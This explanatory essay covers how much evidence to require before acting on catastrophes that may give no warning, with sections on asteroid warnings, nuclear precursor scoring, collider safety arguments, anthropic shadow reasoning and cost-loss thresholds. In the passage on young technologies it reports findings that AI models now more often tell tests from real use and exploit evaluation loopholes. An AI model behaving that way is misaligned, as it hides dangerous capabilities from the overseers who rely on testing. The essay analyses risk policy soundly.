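# How much evidence to require before acting on catastrophes that may give no warning

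## What a catastrophe without precursors is, and who has to decide about one

Governments, regulators and companies sometimes have to decide whether to protect against a disaster that has never happened. They might fund a space telescope, require banks to hold more capital, ban a line of research or delay a product's release. The cost of such a measure is certain and comes early, while the disaster may never occur, and the measure's supporters cannot point to an earlier, smaller event of the same kind. Most safety rules are based on records of past failures, such as how often a type of valve fails or what investigators found after a crash. Without such a record, decision makers have to decide what other evidence would be enough to justify acting.

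The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, was such a case. There was some concern that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that the reaction was impossible, but *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) still counts the test as the first man-made risk to humanity's survival, because people can act only on the best estimate they have at the time. The physicists had to rely on calculation because no smaller atmospheric fire could have settled the question in advance.

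How good a calculation they should have asked for is a question about the *evidentiary standard*, the kind and amount of evidence a decision maker requires before taking a given action. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies, has an unusually clear standard. It sends a notice when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reaches 1%. The standard depends on the action as much as on the danger, since a chance that justifies sending a notice may not justify launching a spacecraft.

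### The vocabulary of warning

A *precursor* is an observable event or condition that tends to come before a catastrophe and shares its causes. An earlier event is useful as evidence only if it shares those causes. Before a failed booster seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for example, engineers had found damaged seals on boosters from earlier flights. Definitions vary in breadth. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident, while the US nuclear regulator uses the word only for events above a set level of severity.

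A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance, as when two airliners cross the same runway seconds apart. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats it as an especially severe precursor, a chain of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

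A *warning shot* is a limited harm or a striking demonstration that makes a larger future danger plain to decision makers. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 was one, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. The essayist Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern had in mind the reaction to Sydney, an erratic Microsoft chatbot of 2023, which some people took as a sign of worse to come and others could dismiss as a minor bug. Gwern is right about the definition. An event's causes determine whether it is a precursor, but it is a warning shot only if decision makers take it as one, and they may ignore a real precursor or react strongly to an unrelated scare.

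A *leading indicator* is a quantity that people measure regularly because they think changes in it signal a coming catastrophe. Bank supervisors, for example, watch how fast credit grows relative to national income. A count of precursors can also be a leading indicator. Precursors are far more common than accidents, so, as the National Academy of Engineering committee pointed out, their trend can show that a system is becoming less safe when there are too few accidents to show a trend.

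Warnings can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning about, or action against, a catastrophe that was not coming. In January 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. It peaked at 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*, and was down to 0.004% in IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), issued on 24 February. This was a false alarm by the definition, but nobody had made a mistake, since the estimated chance of impact had never been above 3.1%. A *miss* is a catastrophe for which no warning was given or no action taken. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 was a miss on a small scale. Astronomers had not seen it coming, and it injured more than a thousand people.

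Reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms. In the reporting systems that the National Academy of Engineering committee examined, a high threshold lets significant events go unreported, while a low one can overwhelm staff with trivial reports until they stop valuing the system. The right threshold depends on how the burden of the precaution compares with the loss it would prevent.

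The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence, which can fall on those who say a thing is dangerous or on those who say it is safe. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas the maker of a new chair can sell it until someone shows that it is unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes both arrangements for AI. Under some approaches, new evidence of risk triggers safeguards, while under others, developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When evidence is scarce, the choice of who carries the burden can by itself decide the outcome, because that side loses by default. Bostrom is wary of settling disputes over risky new procedures this way, and thinks that general rules about the burden easily become too simple.

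### Three ways of lacking precursors

Sometimes the first event is the catastrophe. Bostrom argues that we usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, and that this cannot work for a disaster that leaves no one to learn. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extends the point to disasters that people would survive. A new technology has no past record from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and governments tend to notice a type of risk only after it has struck. The evidence available beforehand is indirect: calculation, experiments on parts of the problem, and comparison with other technologies.

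The legal scholar Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best case for precaution rests on this inability to learn from experience, rather than on uncertainty. A city unsure whether a new road layout is safe can try it on one street and count the collisions. The city may be very uncertain at first, but the trial will reduce that uncertainty with tolerable harm. When the first failure is the catastrophe, waiting provides no such evidence. Wiener does not endorse every precaution, because a measure against one rare catastrophe can divert effort from more pressing dangers or create a catastrophic risk of its own.

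In other cases precursors do happen, but nobody notices or understands them. Investigators commonly find missed signals and dismissed alerts after disasters. The National Academy of Engineering committee's examples include the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Concorde crash. Such lists need some discounting because people who know how an event ended tend to think the ending was obvious, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Investigators also search much harder through the files of flights that crashed than through those of flights that landed, so similar signals that led to nothing go uncounted.

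Warning signs are hardest to recognize in young technologies, where the committee warned that it may be impossible to define precisely which events people should report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could also go undetected before release. A lack of warning signs is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people would have been likely to notice them if the danger were real.

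Precursors can also come too late. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2019 OK, which was 60 to 130 metres across, on the day in July 2019 when it passed Earth well inside the Moon's orbit. They found another, 2020 LD, only after it had gone by. Whether a warning comes too late depends on what people need time to do. A day's notice might be enough to move people away from windows, but not to build a spacecraft that could deflect the asteroid. Even a few years could be too short, because no deflection mission is ready, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from a talk by NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast. NASA did steer a probe into a small asteroid in 2022, which showed that a collision can change an asteroid's path.

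New technologies may leave even less time to act. Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons came only six years before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Future of Humanity Institute brief. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

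Better reporting and more careful testing help when people overlook warning signs. Preparing the response in advance helps when signs come late, because people then need less notice. Neither does much when there is no sign to find. A decision maker often cannot tell which situation applies, because all three look the same before the catastrophe happens.

### Who decides, and what action costs

Four groups of decision makers face this problem in different forms.

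Space agencies decide how thoroughly to search for asteroids, when to alert governments and whether to try to deflect an object. Searching alone is expensive. The estimated cost of NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch in 2028, has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

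Bank supervisors decide how much capital a bank must have, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. They often set the amount by testing whether the bank would survive a hypothetical recession. More capital tends to lower the return to shareholders, and banks argue that it makes loans more expensive.

Health and research authorities decide which experiments to fund, permit or forbid, and which vaccines and equipment to stockpile. Stockpiles cost money and may expire unused. Banning experiments prevents discoveries, including new treatments, and this loss is hard to account for in a budget.

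AI developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and regulators decide what to require of them. Caution can mean delay, lost revenue and a product that refuses harmless requests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn these practices into law, so the company that stood to lose from caution usually also chose the standard of evidence.

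### Why compare fields with such different amounts of warning

Of these groups, space agencies have the most warning. Small asteroid impacts are more frequent than large ones, and Bostrom notes that they help in estimating the probability of large ones, whereas most other threats to human survival have no precedent. Astronomers can also count the asteroids. NASA lists 874 known near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, with about 50 still to find. Once astronomers discover an asteroid, they can usually track it until they know whether it will hit Earth.

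Bank supervisors have a long record of earlier crises, from many countries and several centuries, though they cannot track a coming crisis as astronomers track an asteroid. In biosecurity, influenza and smallpox have caused terrible natural pandemics, but there is no past case of harm from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. There is no past case of an AI catastrophe either. AI systems have already played a part in fraud and cyberattacks, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence on dangers that future capabilities may bring consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

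Comparing AI or biology with astronomy is useful, though it may seem unfair, because it shows what has to be true of a risk before anyone can set a numerical standard for it. After astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, the asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of striking the Moon, until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out too. NASA (2026) explained that the chance changed because astronomers knew the orbit more precisely, not because the orbit had shifted. Astronomers used well-tested laws of motion to calculate a probability from the asteroid's observed positions, and each new observation narrowed the range of possible paths. Other people could also check the result. Three separate centres, including one at NASA and one at the European Space Agency, had all calculated the same 0.004% chance of an Earth impact.

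Banking has some of these features. Supervisors can count past crises, but banks, borrowers and rules all change after each one, so the old frequency may not hold for the new system. Supervisors can estimate what a bank would lose in a given recession more easily than how likely that recession is. For mirror bacteria and an AI catastrophe, there is no past frequency to use and no agreed way to get from a laboratory result to a probability of disaster. Experts' percentages may still be useful, but a 1% threshold would be a poor trigger for action if two competent experts could look at the same evidence and estimate 0.1% and 10%.

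Even in astronomy, an impact probability is available only for asteroids that someone has found. NASA estimates that about 14,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres remain undiscovered. Their average rate of impact is known but their orbits are not, so none of them has a probability to compare with the 1% threshold. Whether a risk allows a numerical standard therefore depends partly on its nature and partly on how much people have already spent on looking for it.

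## Working out what the absence of precursors shows

When nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster, people often argue that the risk must be small because nothing like it has happened. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the quiet period would have been if the danger were real. Three centuries without a flood are decent evidence that a riverside village is safe, but one dry summer is hardly any.

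### Weighing silence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

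The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the danger is real, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology can cause a catastrophe, and several years then pass without a precursor. Assume for simplicity that a harmless technology never produces anything that looks like a precursor, so the chance of seeing none is 1 if the technology is harmless. If a dangerous technology would produce precursors 90% of the time, the chance of seeing none is 0.1, which is also the likelihood ratio. The odds of danger fall from 1/9 to 1/90, a probability of about 1.1%. If a dangerous technology would produce precursors only 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and the odds fall to 0.8/9, a probability of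 about 8.2%.

| Chance that a real danger would have shown precursors | Likelihood ratio of seeing none | Probability of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 1 | 10% |

People who disagree about a quiet record usually disagree about the left-hand column. The figure there is the chance that the danger causes early incidents multiplied by the chance that someone recognizes them. If a technology had an 80% chance of causing incidents, and people had a 25% chance of recognizing them, the figure would be 20%. Better monitoring therefore makes a quiet record more reassuring. Mirror bacteria belong in the bottom row because nobody has made them, so there could not have been an early outbreak, and the lack of one does not change the odds.

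The assumption about harmless technologies makes a lack of incidents look like stronger evidence of safety than it is, because safe products cause scares too. If scares were as common with safe products as precursors are with dangerous ones, a lack of incidents would not be evidence at all. For the same reason, a company that would dismiss an early incident as a fluke, because such things happen with safe products all the time, cannot also cite a lack of incidents as evidence of safety.

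The starting probability has to come from outside Bayes' rule, and base rates from comparable technologies may help in choosing it. The same evidence that lowered the regulator's estimate from 10% to 1.1% would lower a starting estimate of 50% to about 9%.

### Counting quiet years

When everyone agrees that a dangerous event is possible but its frequency is uncertain, statisticians can use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. If the event has not happened in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*.

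The derivation is short. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

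No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, just over 80 years ago. For 80 quiet years, the exact equation gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, and the shortcut gives 3.75%. The quiet record therefore does not exclude an annual chance of 3.7%, which amounts to about 31% over a decade, a risk most people would find alarming. Counting 960 quiet months instead of 80 quiet years leaves the annual bound unchanged, because the bound per month shrinks in the same proportion. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 quiet years.

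The 3.7% bound is the rate at which a record this quiet would have a 1-in-20 chance of occurring, and the true rate may be much lower. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3.7%, because under Bayes' rule that probability would depend on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

It also assumes that the chance is the same in every trial, that one trial does not affect another, and that people would know if the event had happened. For nuclear war, the last assumption is safe but the others are doubtful. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, with different missiles and warning systems, so the 1950s were trials under different conditions. If only the last 20 years resemble the present, the upper bound rises to about 14% a year. If most of the danger comes in a few tense crises, the number of trials is closer to the number of crises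 than to the number of years. When a technology changes from year to year, hardly any of its record applies to its present form.

### A field that does have precursors

A count of quiet years also treats a year of near misses the same as a calm one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead uses its Accident Sequence Precursor program to estimate how close each reported event at a US nuclear power plant came to damaging the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an expert group called for this kind of analysis in 1978. The NRC set up the program in response to that advice and the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in 1979.

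To score an event, analysts set the failed equipment to "failed" in a computer model of that plant, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in core damage. They allow for repairs that the operators could have made in time. In a simplified example, a plant that loses its outside electricity supply has two backup generators, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing, and the core overheats only if both fail. The event would score 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 if one generator had been out for repair that day.

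The NRC calls this score the *conditional core damage probability*. When inspectors find a fault that has not yet caused any trouble, such as a generator that would not have started when needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it lasted. A generator that was useless for three months therefore scores higher than one that was useless for a day. A fault that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor. The threshold can be higher for events such as a reactor shutdown, to screen out routine ones. An event that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress.

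The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio appears on the list of significant precursors more than once. In June 1985 the reactor lost its main supply of cooling water to the steam generators, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve did not close properly. The crew recovered, and the event scored 1 in 100. In 2002 the plant had cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, along with other faults. Nothing had broken open, but the combined score was 6 in 1,000. A simple count of accidents would have left out both events.

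A regulator can use the scores to decide which events deserve attention. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts set aside 141 after a first screening and studied the other 24, of which nine proved to be precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported this way. The decade to 2024 had 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. Two of them, both of which began with the loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. The events also point to particular weaknesses. Backup diesel generators figured in 16 precursors in three years, matching the highest such count in the program's history.

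The NRC found no rising trend in the number of precursors and took this as a sign that its oversight works. The finding supports that conclusion to some extent, but at about seven precursors a year, only a large change would stand out from chance. As with any absence of warning signs, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a real deterioration would have been to show up.

The program works because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, and because engineers broadly agree on how such failures can combine to melt a core. If the model omits a route to disaster, that route adds nothing to the score, however dangerous it is. Analysts could not routinely include earthquakes until the end of 2017, when the NRC finished adding them to its plant models. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant.

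### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Where there are no precursors to score, a calculation may be all there is, as with the fear in 1945 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Such calculations can produce extremely small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that people should not take these numbers at face value, because each is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. To get the probability that matters, they add the chance that it is not:

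P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

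A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but physicists have made bad mistakes even when everyone knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the American "Castle Bravo" hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Other errors come from the underlying theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating, or just from the arithmetic, as when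 NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

If a moderate risk estimate is mistaken, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher and only slightly lower. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so there is no more reason to fear dropping it than holding on to it.

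The weakest part of the example is the chance it assumes of catastrophe if the argument fails. A bad proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. If that chance were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the adjustment would leave the total at one in a billion. Nobody can measure this number, and people will choose very different values for it. The formula therefore gives good grounds for distrusting a tiny estimate that rests on one argument, but it does not provide a reliable replacement.

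### The collider reviews

Physicists have had to defend calculations of this kind in public. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Later, some feared that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

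The main reply was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. Some of these collisions are more energetic than any in the LHC. The argument in effect applies the rule of three to an enormous number of trials. The laboratory's review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cited the Moon's survival and also considered the gas between the stars. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008) relied on the same reasoning and concluded that black holes from the LHC presented "no conceivable danger".

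The comparison is inexact because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving at great speed and may pass straight through, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave something almost at rest. A 1999 analysis central to the RHIC safety case addressed this by tracing hypothetical strangelets from collisions in open space into new stars, where they would have caused visible explosions. It put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. But the argument needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the annual risk.

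Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not destroy the Earth. First, several physical theories predict that any microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if those theories were wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. Third, if that argument also failed, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, the small, dense remains of dead stars, yet astronomers see very old white dwarfs. A disaster would require all three arguments to be wrong. If each had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, the chance of that would be one in a million. The errors may well be related, though, since the same physicists relied on some of the same theory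 throughout.

Ord and colleagues thought the layers were a real improvement but still not enough. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people at stake, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments contained a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit, and they could not see what would justify a figure that low. Many physicists would answer that the chance is far lower, since a mistake in the safety paper would not by itself create a mechanism for destroying the planet. The disagreement is again about the chance of disaster given a flaw, which cannot be measured.

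A lower estimate of a catastrophe's probability does not settle how likely the catastrophe is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If an argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, it hardly matters whether its answer is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰, because the chance of error is far larger than either. A decision maker who receives such a figure would learn more by asking how many independent arguments lead to it and whether anyone outside the project has tried to refute them.

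### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The LHC began colliding particles in 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. One might count that as slight evidence that it is safe. Some philosophers and scientists would say it is no evidence at all, because nobody would be alive to notice if the collider had destroyed the Earth.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made the general case in *Anthropic shadow*. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and exploding stars partly from how often they have happened. But people can only look back on a history that their ancestors survived, and such histories will tend to contain fewer deadly events than the true rate implies. Estimates based on the past would then be too low, and the error would be larger for deadlier events. "Anthropic" refers to reasoning about what observers can learn from their own existence,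 and the "shadow" is the histories that nobody could live to see.

In their example, the probability P of a giant eruption in each period is 0.5, and the probability Q that humanity survives an eruption is 0.1. A period can then pass without an eruption (probability 0.5), with an eruption that people survive (0.05), or with an eruption that kills everyone (0.45). Of the periods that people survive, 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. Survivors who look back will therefore tend to find eruptions in about 1 period in 11, when the true chance is 1 in 2. If they estimate the chance from that record, they will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

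Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation shows what survivors would probably see if the true chance were 1 in 2. Survivors instead need to know which true chance best explains what they do see, and to work that out they have to count their own survival as evidence.

Likelihood ratios show how much this omission matters. Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. *Given that they survived*, this record is about 4 times as probable if the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period as if it is 1 in 11, which is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors describe. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 39% at the 1-in-11 rate and only about 1 in 700 at the 1-in-2 rate, so survival favours the lower rate by a factor of about 280. Together, the record and the survival favour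 1 in 11 by about 70 to 1. More generally, if P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of surviving with a record of *k* eruptions in *n* periods is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ. Because Qᵏ does not contain P, the deadliness of eruptions does not affect the estimate of how often they occur, and the best estimate is the observed frequency.

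The argument then depends on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. A defender of the anthropic shadow can say that they may not, because they could never have observed anything else, just as a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that the size of the holes has no connection with the number of small fish in the pond, while humanity's survival is connected with the rate of deadly eruptions. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology but whose life never depended on it. The Martian can take humanity's survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same records has the same evidence, except for knowing that they are the human, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the conclusion.

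An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the point with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Someone who thinks survival shows nothing should not care which gun to use for a second round. Yet players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about 1 time in 1,000. After this argument, a commenter who had defended the anthropic shadow conceded that treating existence as a certainty looked incoherent.

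Thomas's argument is still open to dispute. It relies on the ordinary rule that one's confidence that a coin will land heads should match its known chance of landing heads. When the result affects how many people will ever live, the rule can give inconsistent answers depending on whether people apply it before or after learning which person they are. Thomas applies it afterwards and expects others to object. The shadow can also return if there are so many inhabited planets that some observers exist whatever the rate of disasters, and if people should reason as though they were picked at random from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* treats that choice of group as arbitrary, and *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow does not arise either in the more common version, where people reason as though picked at random from all actual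 observers. Thomas's case is stronger, since the shadow seems to need assumptions that few people would make for any other purpose.

The dispute also affects the safety case for particle colliders. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival could not show that cosmic disasters are rare. They instead worked out a limit on the rate of such disasters from the age of the Earth relative to other planets. Ord and colleagues cite this as a proven flaw in the RHIC safety case that went unnoticed for five years while the machine was running. If Thomas is right, there was no such flaw, and the mistake was in the correction. Either way, able people made a mistake in an argument about the end of the world, which supports the broader point that calculations are fallible.

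In practice, the answer matters less than the philosophy suggests. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that disasters able to destroy the Earth's cosmic neighbourhood happen at most once in 2.5 billion years on average, at 95% confidence. Without their correction, Thomas gets once in 4.5 billion years by applying the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The difference would not change any policy. In the eruption model, the correction cannot exceed a factor of 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the event. If humanity would survive nine times out of ten, the correction raises the estimate by at most 11%. It can reach a factor of ten only if at least nine events in ten would kill everyone.

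The shadow matters most when an event would leave no survivors. On that view, even a very long history without such an event shows nothing about its rate. But people can look for evidence elsewhere, as the physicists did with white dwarfs, because nobody's existence depends on whether a particular distant star has survived. For a new technology, the dispute over the shadow makes little difference. Even if Thomas is right and survival counts fully as evidence, 20 years without a catastrophe only rule out annual risks above about 14%.

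## Working out how likely a catastrophe must be before action pays

The probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile depends on what it costs, how well it works and how much there is to lose, so a government that knew the exact probability of catastrophe would still need to consider all three before deciding whether to act.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the risk, so that an *e* of one half means it halves the probability. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is *p* × *L*. With it, the government pays *C* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The precaution is the cheaper choice on average if

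*C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

The right-hand side of the last expression is the action threshold. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss, then *e* × *L* is $500 billion and the threshold is 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

| Change to the example | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
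| The precaution costs $10 billion | 2% |
| The precaution costs $100 million | 0.02% |
| The loss would be $10 trillion | 0.02% |
| The loss would be $100 billion | 2% |
| The precaution removes all of the risk | 0.1% |
| The precaution removes 5% of the risk | 2% |

If the precaution removed less than 0.1% of the risk, the threshold would be above 100%, so even a certain catastrophe would not justify the cost. Arguments about precaution usually concern *p*, but *e* can matter just as much. Estimating *e* is also hard for a catastrophe without precursors, because nobody has had the chance to see whether the precaution works.

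People who use weather forecasts apply a simpler version of the rule. A fruit grower who can protect a $20,000 crop by burning $1,000 of fuel should light the heaters whenever the chance of a killing frost is above 5%. The grower faces this choice many times, so over the years the crops saved should be worth more than the fuel burned. A government may face a particular catastrophe only once, but it faces many different risks, and applying the rule to all of them should keep its total losses low. This reasoning fails if one catastrophe could leave the government no later decisions in which to offset the loss, a problem discussed below in connection with extreme stakes.

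Most actions taken at a low threshold will be responses to false alarms. Suppose a government paid $1 billion to guard against each of 500 separate threats, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. It would spend $500 billion and prevent $1 trillion in losses on average, for a net saving of $500 billion. But about 499 of the 500 threats would come to nothing. Few officials would keep their jobs with that record, and people still cite the 1976 US vaccination program against swine flu, which never became a pandemic, as an overreaction. False alarms are a sign of a bad threshold only if they are more common or more expensive than the rule implied.

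The threshold also determines how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. A regulator who starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 to reach 0.2%. If the precaution cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the same regulator would need a ratio of about 200. A regulator who starts at 1% is already above the 0.2% threshold for the $1 billion precaution, and would need fairly strong evidence of safety, with a ratio below about 0.2, to justify doing nothing. The same laboratory result can therefore be enough for one measure and far too little for another, so a regulator can't judge whether there is enough evidence without knowing which measure is proposed.

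People who agree on all the facts may still have different thresholds because they count different losses. In the example, a company that would have to pay only $10 billion of a $1 trillion loss has a threshold of 20%, a hundred times society's. People may also count different costs, since *C* should include any harm the precaution does as well as its price.

Economists usually discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. A $100 benefit a century from now is worth about $14 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and only $2 at 4% (Pindyck 2006, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*). For a catastrophe a century away, those rates would raise the 0.2% threshold to about 1.4% and 10% respectively. Economists disagree about the right rate, so two careful analysts could accept the same probability and still disagree about whether to act.

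### The value of waiting

The rule as it stands compares acting now with never acting. Often it is also possible to wait, learn more and then decide. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and would make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and then stay there. With a discount rate of 10%, a factory built now is worth $1,100 on average, a gain of $300. But a company that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, can expect a gain of $386 in today's money. The freedom to wait is worth the difference, $86. Waiting also means losing a year of sales, and if the factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the benefit of learning the price first, so the company should build at once.

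Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its *option value*. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental policy, Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Henry. They were concerned with choices such as whether to clear a forest before anyone knows what it is worth. Dixit and Pindyck later developed a closely related idea for business investment. A company that spends money it cannot recover gives up the chance to learn first, and they count the loss of that chance as part of the investment's cost.

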